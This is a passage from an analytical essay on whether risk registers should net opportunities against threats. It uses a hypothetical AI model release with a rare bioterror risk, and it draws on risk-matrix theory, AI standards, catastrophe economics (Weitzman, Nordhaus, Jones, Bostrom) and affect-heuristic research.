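Whether an event counts as a threat or an opportunity can depend on the plan's assumptions. *The Threat-Opportunity Risk Matrix Paradox* (Hopkinson, 2021) shows that changing the plan can reverse a manager's ranking of three risks.

In his example, events A, B and C would each add $100,000 to a project's cost. Their probabilities are 70%, 50% and 30%, so their expected costs are $70,000, $50,000 and $30,000, and the manager ranks them ABC. To be prudent, the project's sponsor then adds the full $300,000 to the budget. Each threat becomes an opportunity, because the project saves $100,000 if the event doesn't happen.

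| Risk | Expected cost as a threat | Expected saving as an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% × $100,000 = $70,000 | 30% × $100,000 = $30,000 |
| B | 50% × $100,000 = $50,000 | 50% × $100,000 = $50,000 |
| C | 30% × $100,000 = $30,000 | 70% × $100,000 = $70,000 |

The order is now CBA, although the events and the possible responses are the same as before. A mirrored matrix gives the same reversal.

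Hopkinson's remedy is to rank risks by how much a response would improve the expected result. Suppose the manager can prevent the damage from any one of the events for $40,000. For A, this replaces an expected cost of $70,000 with a certain cost of $40,000, an improvement of $30,000. If the manager describes A as an opportunity instead, the response replaces an expected saving of $30,000 with a certain saving of $60,000 ($100,000 less the $40,000 spent), which is also an improvement of $30,000. The same calculation gives a $10,000 improvement for B and a $10,000 loss for C under either description. The ranking is therefore A, B, C both times, and a response to C isn't worth its cost.

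The AI company could run into the same paradox with fraud. If it put the $500 million loss into its budget, fraud would become an opportunity, a 20% chance of saving $500 million, with a score of 3 × 3 = 9. The total score would rise from +3 to +27. The total expected value would still be $1.8 billion, provided the company subtracted the $500 million now in its budget.

Ranking by response could raise the attack's priority considerably. Suppose the company could spend $200 million to halve the chance of either fraud or the attack. Halving the chance of fraud would save $200 million on average, so the company would only break even. Halving the chance of the attack would save $500 million on average, a net gain of $300 million. The attack therefore comes first, even though it has the lowest score in the register. But this ranking requires an estimate of how far a safeguard would reduce a 1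 in 10,000 chance, and the company may have little evidence to base it on.

Hopkinson also mentions ranking by standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their average and doesn't depend on the budget either. In his example, B comes first at $50,000, and A and C tie at about $46,000. In the example register, the standard deviation is about $100 billion for the attack, $2.3 billion for medical research and $200 million for fraud. The attack ranks far above everything else, and scoring opportunities beside it doesn't change that. But standard deviation doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion benefit would tie with the attack for first place.

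### What organisations do in practice

How much this matters depends on how many organisations combine opportunities and threats. Verbraeck and colleagues ran an online survey for the Association for Project Management (APM), a British professional body. The APM sent it to its roughly 450 corporate members and asked them to pass it on to staff who deal with project risk. Ninety-six people began the survey and 79 finished it. About 85% of the organisations had their main operations in the UK, and around half of the respondents had more than 20 years' experience.

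| Practice | Larger projects | Smaller projects |
|---|---|---|
| Identify opportunities as well as threats | 75% | Under half |
| Put opportunities in the risk register | 62% | About 32% |
| Count opportunities in cost and schedule estimates | Under half | About 25% |
| Include opportunities in simulations | Under half | Under 15% |

Large projects fairly often list threats and opportunities together, but they less often use opportunities to improve their estimates. By contrast, 94% of respondents asked about one recent project said that its estimates took threats into account. One respondent wanted opportunities kept out of business cases because they are "made of snow", while risks are "made of concrete".

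Some respondents had seen netting go wrong. One described project managers who include opportunities in a simulation without being certain they will pursue them. This shrinks what the respondent called the "risk pot", and when the opportunities come to nothing, the managers find they underestimated the project's exposure. This is only one comment, but it matches the problem with the company's missing reserve quite closely.

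The survey also casts doubt on the idea that threats and opportunities are the same kind of thing. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that an opportunity often involves a conscious choice whether to seize it. If managers think of an opportunity as something they can decide to have, they may well give it a high likelihood, which would raise its score, though the survey didn't test this. Verbraeck and colleagues point out that if a firm builds an uncertain saving into its price to win a contract, the saving becomes a threat, because the firm loses money if the saving doesn't materialise.

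More than 55% of respondents opposed separating the two management processes, while over 30% favoured it. They split about evenly on whether a separate register for opportunities would help. Participation was voluntary, and Verbraeck and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with problems may have been more likely to reply. At a workshop about the results in February 2023, the organisers asked participants to write a risk of any kind on a card, and all 30 cards described threats.

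Boards seem to do much of their weighing of threats and opportunities outside the risk register. Bryce, Ashby and Ring (2024), in *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity*, interviewed 30 people from 29 UK organisations, mostly current or former directors, and checked their findings with two focus groups. They placed boards on a scale from "prescriptive", which means relying on documented procedures and concentrating on threats, to "principled", which means being more informal and more interested in opportunities. Few boards were at either extreme, and a board could move along the scale from one decision to the next.

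The registers these directors described were mainly about threats. Bryce and colleagues suggest that boards using them to start strategic discussions may be "blinkered" and miss chances to create value. One chief executive wanted the register to include things that could go right. But another director, discussing whether to open a new office, described weighing the possible losses against what they would miss by not opening it, without needing a register to do so. A board that weighs decisions this way could overlook a possible catastrophe even if nobody adds up a score.

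One focus group member worried about the informal approach, describing very successful boards that assumed they were managing risk every day but, on closer inspection, hadn't considered how their risks were linked. Such remarks show how directors think about risk, but the study didn't measure whether either approach led to better decisions or caught more severe threats.

Directors also disagreed about whether a number could express how much risk a board was willing to take. One said it would be lovely if a board could settle on 4.3 and then work out what to do, but clearly impossible. A board that received +3 from the company's register would have much the same difficulty working out what to do.

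### Whether one process needs one total

Hillson, who favours a single process for threats and opportunities, thinks that recording only threats does real harm. *Tackling risk depression* (Hillson, 2016) describes staff who arrive at risk workshops with a sense of doom and managers who regard the risk specialist as a troublemaker. Teams become defensive and stop looking for improvements. Hillson argues that they also tend to miss their targets, because some threats always get through and no unexpected gains make up for them.

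His best example is a NASA programme to develop technology for space exploration. Its process for managing threats was rigorous, but the programme wasn't producing the breakthroughs it needed. When its office held a workshop to look for opportunities, it found eight that might help the programme past a bottleneck. That is a good reason to look for opportunities in an organised way, but it doesn't show that the programme needed to put them in the same register as its threats, let alone combine their scores.

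Most of Hillson's argument doesn't depend on combining threats and opportunities into one total. A company could discuss both at the same workshop, give each an owner and review them every month without subtracting one from the other. People may still find these meetings less discouraging than meetings about threats alone. Hillson even recommends setting separate thresholds for the size of opportunities.

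Two parts of Hillson's case come closer to netting. He lists "permit trade-offs" among the benefits of a combined process, meaning that gains can make up for some of the damage from threats. In *The double life of risk* (Hillson, 2014), he also recommends using the same matrices and simulations for opportunities and threats, with only the sign of the impact changed. However, a simulation can include both without reducing them to one number. It can show how often the project loses money and how bad the worst runs are, as well as the average.

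Lev Virine recommends expected value to project managers as a simple way to make better choices, but acknowledges in *Practical project risk management in 60 minutes* (2011) that a loss can be so severe that no opportunity fully compensates for it. A company that accepts that the attack would be such a loss can still use a combined process for everything else.

An early proposal for a combined process kept risks and opportunities partly separate. Kähkönen and Artto (2000), in *Balancing project risks and opportunities*, wanted firms bidding for contracts to understand how the two might "neutralize each other". But they recommended separate maps for risks and opportunities, so that people could discuss every entry on its own. They also recommended partly separate checklists, because people usually have to think differently when they switch from looking for risks to looking for opportunities.

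Some threats and opportunities need to be considered together, because pursuing one changes the other. According to *Project opportunity*, a paper for project managers, most types of opportunity increase a project's overall risk. Suppose the AI company gives many more laboratories access to the model's biological abilities. This doubles the chance of faster medical research to 60% but triples the chance of the attack to 3 in 10,000. The expected value of the release falls from $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion, but the total score rises from +3 to +7, because medical research moves up a likelihood band and the attack doesn't. The combined score is therefore misleading here, but it is still useful to discuss the two together, because separate registers could fail to show the connection.

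### What the AI standards ask for

The main AI risk standards ask organisations to consider both benefits and harms, but none tells them to subtract one from the other. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary, asks organisations to document an AI system's potential benefits and potential costs separately, along with the likelihood and size of each beneficial or harmful impact. Someone must then weigh the two sides to decide whether development or deployment should go ahead, but the framework doesn't supply a formula or ask for a net figure.

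NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes would not affect how users compare benefits with harms.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. It builds on ISO 31000, including its definition of risk, which covers both good and bad effects. ISO 31000 comes closest to letting benefits offset harms in its advice on responding to a risk. It lists taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity as one option, and it advises organisations to balance the benefits of a response against its costs and disadvantages. A company that follows this advice may accept more danger for a larger gain, but it doesn't have to put both on one scale or add them up.

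ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI, and auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. The organisation must determine which risks and opportunities it needs to address, and must separately assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. It could meet these requirements with one register or several, and it doesn't have to combine the entries into a total.

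NIST's newest draft in this area focuses more on comparing risks across a whole organisation. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, explains how registers of technology risks can feed into a single risk profile for executives. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" among the subjects, alongside privacy and supply chains. The aim is to describe all these risks in comparable terms so that executives can divide resources among them. Executives would then weigh an AI catastrophe against supply chain failures when choosing which risks to list, but a gain in productivity wouldn't cancel out the risk of catastrophe.

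## Whether expected value hides catastrophes or magnifies them

An expected value in dollars has no severity ceiling, so unlike a matrix score it keeps falling as a catastrophe gets worse. The example register's total expected value is +$1.8 billion. If the attack did ten times as much damage, its expected loss would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion and the total would fall to −$7.2 billion, while the total matrix score would stay at +3.

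A board that received only the net expected value would therefore get some warning of a large enough catastrophe, because the number would turn negative. This is an advantage of measuring in money rather than scores. But it depends on the estimates in the sum being roughly right, and the company has the least evidence for the most important estimate.

### How little it takes to change the sign

Without the attack, the register's total would be +$2.8 billion. The release breaks even when the attack's expected loss is equally large:

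probability × $10 trillion = $2.8 billion

The break-even probability is 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600. The company's estimate is 1 in 10,000, so the total turns negative if the attack is just 2.8 times as likely as staff think.

Errors in the other entries matter much less. If the productivity gain vanished, the total would fall only to zero. If fraud were certain instead of 80% likely, the total would drop by $100 million.

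An error of 2.8 times is small for an event that has never happened. Suppose, as before, that one expert puts the chance of the attack at 1 in 200 and another at 1 in a million. The first estimate gives a total of −$47.2 billion and the second +$2.79 billion. If the board trusts both experts equally, the average probability is about 1 in 400 and the total is −$22.2 billion. The optimist's estimate is so small that the average is almost exactly half the pessimist's. Published estimates for real biological attacks also differ widely.

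The break-even probability is probably more useful to a board than a total of "+$1.8 billion", which sounds like a finding. The board can see what it has to be confident about if the result is stated as "worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic-scale attack is below 1 in 3,600".

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose staff arrived at 1 in 10,000 by reasoning that the model can't help with certain laboratory steps, and that attackers without this help nearly always fail. Their figure is right only if this reasoning is right. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that every scientific estimate of a rare catastrophe depends on its reasoning in this way, and that when the estimate is very low, the chance that the reasoning is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself.

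Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A risk report gives only P(X | A). Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the second term comes to one in a million. The probability is then about a thousand times the one in the report.

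For the attack, suppose there is a 5% chance that the company's analysis is wrong and that, if so, the true probability is 1 in 100:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

That is about 1 in 1,700, which raises the attack's expected loss to $5.95 billion and lowers the register's total to −$3.15 billion. About 84% of the new probability comes from the chance of error.

Five per cent is a plausible error rate, because mistakes are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

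Their best example is a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and physicists estimated the chance at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took around 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far more than the estimate itself. The physicists had in fact made a mistake. They had treated the survival of the Earth as evidence of safety, but any observer has to be on a planet that survived, however dangerous such collisions are. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. (Their corrected estimate was lower still, at under one in a trillion.)

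Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake is more likely to have made a near-zero estimate too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. This is less convincing for 1 in 10,000 than for one in a billion, since the true chance of the attack could well be one in a million. But if the estimate is too high, the register is off by at most $1 billion, while if it is too low, the register could be missing a loss many times larger.

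Choosing P(X | not A) is harder. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be, and in this case it determines whether the total is positive or negative. If staff used 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total would be +$1.35 billion. At 1 in 100, a 2% chance of error is enough to make the total negative, but at 1 in 1,000 the chance of error would have to exceed 20%.

A second analysis would help more than arguing about that number. If another team reached 1 in 10,000 by an independent route, also with a 5% chance of error, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.25% and the total would recover to +$1.55 billion. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for taking this approach. Physicists argued that any black holes the machine made would evaporate, then used evidence from dense stars to show that even stable ones would grow too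 slowly to matter. Two teams studying the attack might find it harder to work independently, because both would probably start from the same few past cases of bioterrorism.

### What one number leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on the probability, the total would still be a single number. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. They defined risk as the full list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The list includes an extra entry for whatever nobody has thought of.

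They object that multiplying can give a low chance of great damage and a high chance of little damage the same product, although these are "clearly not the same thing at all". If the company's register listed a $1 billion tax it was sure to pay instead of the attack, the total would still be +$1.8 billion.

Economists' standard reply is to convert each outcome into utility, a measure of how good or bad it is for people, before averaging. A huge loss can then count for more than its dollar value. Kaplan and Garrick accept that this is possible, but only "at the cost of a great loss of information".

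Whether the loss of information matters depends on what the board has to decide. If it only has to choose between releasing the model and not releasing it, and everyone agrees on the probabilities and utilities, a correct average is enough. But the board also has to choose safeguards, and a safeguard against frequent fraud is useless against a rare attack. As TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook, points out, one expected value can't show whether many small losses or a few enormous ones are responsible for it. Kaplan and Garrick's alternative is the kind of curve described earlier, which gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount. For the three threats in the example register, it has three steps:

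| Loss in a year | Chance |
|---|---|
| $0.5 billion or more | 84% |
| $1 billion or more | 16% |
| About $10 trillion | 0.01% |

The last row makes clear that the attack is a rare catastrophe, not a small, regular loss. Expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes, keeps part of this information in a single figure.

Kaplan and Garrick thought a single curve was not enough, because analysts are also unsure of the probabilities. They proposed a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. In the company's case, one curve might end at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 200. Kaplan and Garrick also let analysts separate different kinds of damage, such as the deaths and lost property combined in the $10 trillion figure for the attack.

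Curves that keep all this detail can't always be ranked. One option may be safer for small losses and another for large ones, and somebody then has to choose. Kaplan and Garrick considered that unavoidable. They also accepted weighing risks alongside benefits. "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" they wrote, meaning that a rational person takes a risk only for the benefit that comes with it, and not even then if the same benefit is available with less danger. On this view, the same decision should take into account both the attack and the medical research, though not necessarily by adding them into one total.

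### The dismal theorem

In the example register, the attack costs exactly $10 trillion, but a worse one is conceivable. Suppose each tenfold increase in damage makes an attack ten times less likely. A $100 trillion attack then has a 1 in 100,000 chance and lowers the total by another $1 billion, as does a $1 quadrillion attack with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. These two entries bring the total to −$0.2 billion, and every further entry lowers it by another $1 billion. If each tenfold increase instead made an attack a hundred times less likely, the extra entries would subtract $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, and the total would settle at about +$1.69 billion. Nobody has the data to say which pattern is right.

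The economist Martin Weitzman made this problem famous in the context of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the dismal theorem. It has roughly three premises:

1. The probability of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly as they get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail.
2. Nobody knows enough to put a firm limit on the damage.
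3. As people have less and less left to consume, each further loss hurts more, without limit.

Under these conditions, the probability of a disaster shrinks more slowly than its harm grows. There is then no limit to how much society should give up today to have a little more in the worst futures, so cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

Weitzman argues for a fat tail because we have to estimate probabilities from limited data. We can learn a lot about ordinary outcomes from past observations, but very little about extreme ones. Even if the true distribution is a thin-tailed bell curve, an analyst who doesn't know how wide it is has to average over many possible widths, and the average has a fat tail. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) illustrates how much difference the tail can make by fitting a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve to the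 same two probabilities for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide: 50% for at least 3°C and 15% for at least 4.5°C. The probability of warming of 10°C or more is 1.4% under the fat-tailed curve and 7 in 10 million under the thin-tailed one.

Nordhaus's 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, disputes each premise. On the first, he says that scientists' knowledge of the climate comes mostly from physics, not only from sampling past outcomes. On the second, he uses Antarctic ice cores to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, and such a limit would remove the infinite result.

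Nordhaus answers the third premise with the example of a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay almost regardless of the odds, even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Societies don't behave like this, and he thinks they are right not to.

Nordhaus also looked at how fat the tail of economic disasters has been, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the observations, mainly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. In his simplified version of the theorem, the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to cᵏ, where c is consumption, and the value of an extra unit of consumption is c^−α, where α measures aversion to risk. The expected value of that extra unit is finite if α is less than k + 1. Nordhaus takes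 k to be about 3 and concludes that α would have to be at least 4 for the expected value to be infinite, which is higher than economists normally observe.

The margin seems to be thinner than that. Nordhaus fitted his slope to cumulative probabilities, where a slope of 3 corresponds to k = 2 in his formula, so the threshold should be 3. His slope for the worst disasters was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, and Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for α. We also can't learn much about the end of civilisation from data on countries that recovered or at least kept publishing statistics.

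In his 2011 article, Weitzman calls the infinity a "side show" and says the real trouble is that the answer depends on obscure choices about the tail. The example register has the same trouble. Suppose we cap the damage at the value of every life on Earth. At the $10 million per life common in American policy, that is $80 quadrillion for about 8 billion people. In the version where each tenfold increase in damage is ten times less likely, three larger attacks fit under the cap and the total is −$1.2 billion. With a cap of $100 trillion, it would be +$0.8 billion. Both totals are finite, but whether the release looks worthwhile depends on the cap.

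He adds that uncertainty about the tail shouldn't leave us neutral. If one adviser says a house needs full fire insurance and an equally credible one says such houses hardly ever burn down, the owner shouldn't flip a coin, because losing an uninsured house is much worse than buying insurance that turns out to be unnecessary. In a later article, Weitzman described the theorem's main value as a "warning flag" that analysts should take extreme damages seriously.

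By then the two economists held fairly similar views. Nordhaus found no "loaded gun" in the climate data but wanted analysts to stay alert to tail events, and mentioned "robotic enslavement" as one of the more exotic ones. Weitzman's list of possible global catastrophes includes "runaway rogue computers". Corey Dethier argues that they disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities a policymaker should consider at all.

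### When tiny chances take over

Nordhaus's asteroid illustrates the opposite worry, that expected value gives rare catastrophes too much weight. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has positive expected value.

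Someone could do the same to the example register by adding a one in a billion chance that the release causes a loss of $10 quintillion, perhaps by preventing future generations from existing. This entry subtracts $10 billion, which brings the total to −$8.2 billion. Expected value is useless as a guide if anyone can stop any project by naming a large enough disaster.

The argument assumes that stakes have no limit. If we keep the cap of $80 quadrillion, a one in a billion chance can lower the expected value by at most $80 million. Any cap has the drawback of being a severity ceiling, although this one is millions of times higher than the company's top band.

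The argument also assumes that an action has tiny chances only of causing a catastrophe, not of preventing one. Critics told Ord and colleagues that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two chances cancel. A company can't dismiss the risk of a terrorist attack this way, because people can describe, step by step, how a model might help a terrorist. But a model might also help to stop a pandemic, so the company would have to estimate both chances rather than assume that they are equal.

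For AI, the simplest reply is that the probabilities under discussion aren't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should examine it seriously. It considers Pascal's mugging irrelevant because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Even the register's 1 in 10,000 would add up to about a 5% chance of at least one attack if ten companies each ran that risk every year for 50 years.

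### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has worked out how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for AI-driven growth. In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g, which Jones sets at 10%, and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, the probability that people are still alive is e^(−δT), and if they are, they consume e^(gT) times as much as before.

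Society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. Jones shows that this happens when

v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

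How fast v rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, utility is logarithmic and v rises by one each time the logarithm of consumption does. If δ is 1%, then g / δ is 10, so society stops using the AI when v has risen from 6 to 10. Consumption has to rise 55-fold for that, which takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%, so society stops after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, g / δ is 5, already below v's starting value of 6, and society shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones says that his values for δ are "completely made up".

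His second model does not need them. Society faces a one-time chance of extinction when it adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest chance worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme form of what economists call a singularity. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

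| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The figures for infinite consumption are low because utility has an upper limit when γ is 2. With today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, so infinite consumption would raise it only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay the same, that gain would justify a risk of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver much of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

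Longer lives have no such limit because they are "in the same units" as extinction, since both affect how long people live. That is why halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk so much. Giving more weight to the future widens the gap. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect deaths, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate, since all future generations would live longer too.

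Jones's method keeps extinction visible because its result is the tolerable chance of extinction. Its weakness is that this result ranges from 1.9% to 95.1%, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. Jones also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many would disagree.

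Tom Houlden added the option of a pause in an online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. The corrected version recommends pausing in some cases where the original didn't. The mistake is a small example of the problem that Ord and colleagues described.

Jones estimates how much safety spending is justified in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of output a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of output a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison,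 Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a 0.3% risk of death from Covid-19.

Jones's newest work, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), suggests that the benefits may come later than the dangers. He compares the economy to a chain. Growth takes off only when AI has automated nearly all the links, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking a virology lab. Conversable Economist (2026) summarises his forecast in the title *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*. If such delays halved both gains in the example register, the total would fall to +$0.15 billion and the break-even probability to about 1 in 8,700.

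Nick Bostrom reaches a much more permissive conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when people alive today should want AI that far surpasses human intelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies", he writes (quoted in Jack Clark's *Import AI 445*, 2026). If superintelligence could give someone 400 more years instead of 40, accepting any risk of death below 90% would raise their expected lifespan. Bostrom's fuller models also account for progress in safety, quality of life and a preference for sooner over later, but he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many sets of assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to the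 required capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

The analysis counts only people who already exist. When Bostrom posted the paper, he said he had left out the impersonal perspective, which would also count the future that extinction destroys. In the discussion that followed, he added that he wouldn't defend the narrower view as the correct one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. When another critic said the paper shouldn't guide society's decisions, Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually consider even less, since they care little about people in other countries, let alone those in future millennia.

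Longer lives would also dominate the example register. Forty extra years of life for 8 billion people, at $250,000 a year, are worth $80 quadrillion. If the company thought its model had a one in a million chance of achieving this, the expected gains would rise by $80 billion, and the total would stay positive until the chance of the attack reached about 1 in 120.

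## How people judge rare harms when benefits are in view

The calculations so far take the figures in the example register as given, but in a real company someone has to estimate them. Staff who have just been thinking about faster medical research might give the attack a lower likelihood or severity than they would have otherwise. Pairing benefits with risks could therefore bias the estimates before anyone calculates a score.

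### Why useful things seem safer

Since the 1970s, several surveys have found that people who think a technology is more beneficial also tend to think it is less risky. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured this pattern in two ways and found it robust. People who liked a technology overall rated its benefits high and its risks low, and those who disliked it did the reverse.

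Actual risks and benefits probably tend to rise together, because societies ban or abandon dangerous things that do little good. They also rise together in the AI model's biological abilities.

Alhakami and Slovic's results had two plausible explanations. People might base their ratings of both risk and benefit on a general feeling of liking or disliking, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. Or they might weigh the pros and cons carefully and report the balance even when asked only about risk. In that case, the risk ratings they entered in a register would already be net of benefits.

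Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to distinguish between the explanations by putting people under time pressure. They asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, and the rest had no time limit. If the pattern came from careful weighing, time pressure should have weakened it.

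The inverse relation between the students' risk and benefit ratings was stronger under the time limit. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings across students, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. The average was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the figures were −0.71 and +0.07. But when the researchers correlated each student's own ratings across items, the gap was much smaller (−0.45 with the limit, −0.33 without) and only borderline significant. Even the students without a time limit took only about 5.5 seconds per item, so the experiment is a better model of staff rushing through a long register than of a team studying one threat for a month.

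In a second experiment, 219 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text about each and rated it again. One group read only that the benefits were high, another that the benefits were low, a third that the risks were high, and a fourth that the risks were low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power mentioned independence from imported oil and almost unlimited electricity but not accidents, so readers had no obvious reason to change their view of the danger.

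The texts changed the rating they targeted only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and didn't change in 31%. For example, after people read the text on nuclear power's low risks, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. This is a tendency that many individuals didn't show.

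### How well the finding has held up

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 adults in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. The table shows how the texts about risk changed people's ratings of benefit, and vice versa.

| Text | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk −0.62 |
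| Benefits are low | Risk −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit +0.74 |

The first row shows the effect that could hide a catastrophe. Risk ratings also fell slightly among people who read that the benefits were low, so praising the benefits lowered ratings by about half a point more on a ten-point scale. On a scale with five bands, that would be roughly a fifth of a band. It could move an entry across a nearby boundary, but the attack isn't close to one. A similar bias would matter more if staff wrote down probabilities, because a fairly small error in the attack's probability can change the sign of the register's expected value. Nobody knows how half a point on a rating scale translates into a probability.

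The largest effect in the table was in the opposite direction, with people who read about high risks lowering their opinion of the benefits by a full point. A frank description of the attack might therefore make staff less optimistic about productivity and medical research. If so, pairing would make the company more cautious.

The explanation is unsettled. Efendic and colleagues did not measure whether feelings caused the changes, and they suggest that some people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. They also cite a 2019 study that failed to find the inverse relation. Katherine Fox-Glassman, reviewing a plan to replicate some of the original 1970s research, noted that the relation was inconsistent between the two earlier studies. *Is Reliance on the Affect Heuristic Associated With Age?* (2022) concludes that people's use of such shortcuts depends on the context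 or the thing they are judging and is not a stable trait that changes with age, so results about food preservatives may not apply to AI.

### Rating risks and benefits together or apart

In most of this research, the same people rated both risks and benefits, so answering one question might have influenced the other. To test this, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, randomly assigned 602 Swedish adults, aged 19 to 35, to rate 64 activities for risk only, benefit only, or both. The activities included skydiving, vaccination, buying stocks and playing chess.

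The correlation between average risk and benefit ratings was −0.85 when the same people gave both and −0.86 when separate groups gave them. Average risk ratings were also about the same whether or not people also rated benefits. Asking about benefits seems to make little difference to risk ratings, perhaps because people who rate the risk of an activity such as skydiving already know its benefits. Employees of an AI company also know what its model is good for, so if their enthusiasm lowers their estimates of its dangers, a register that lists only threats may not help.

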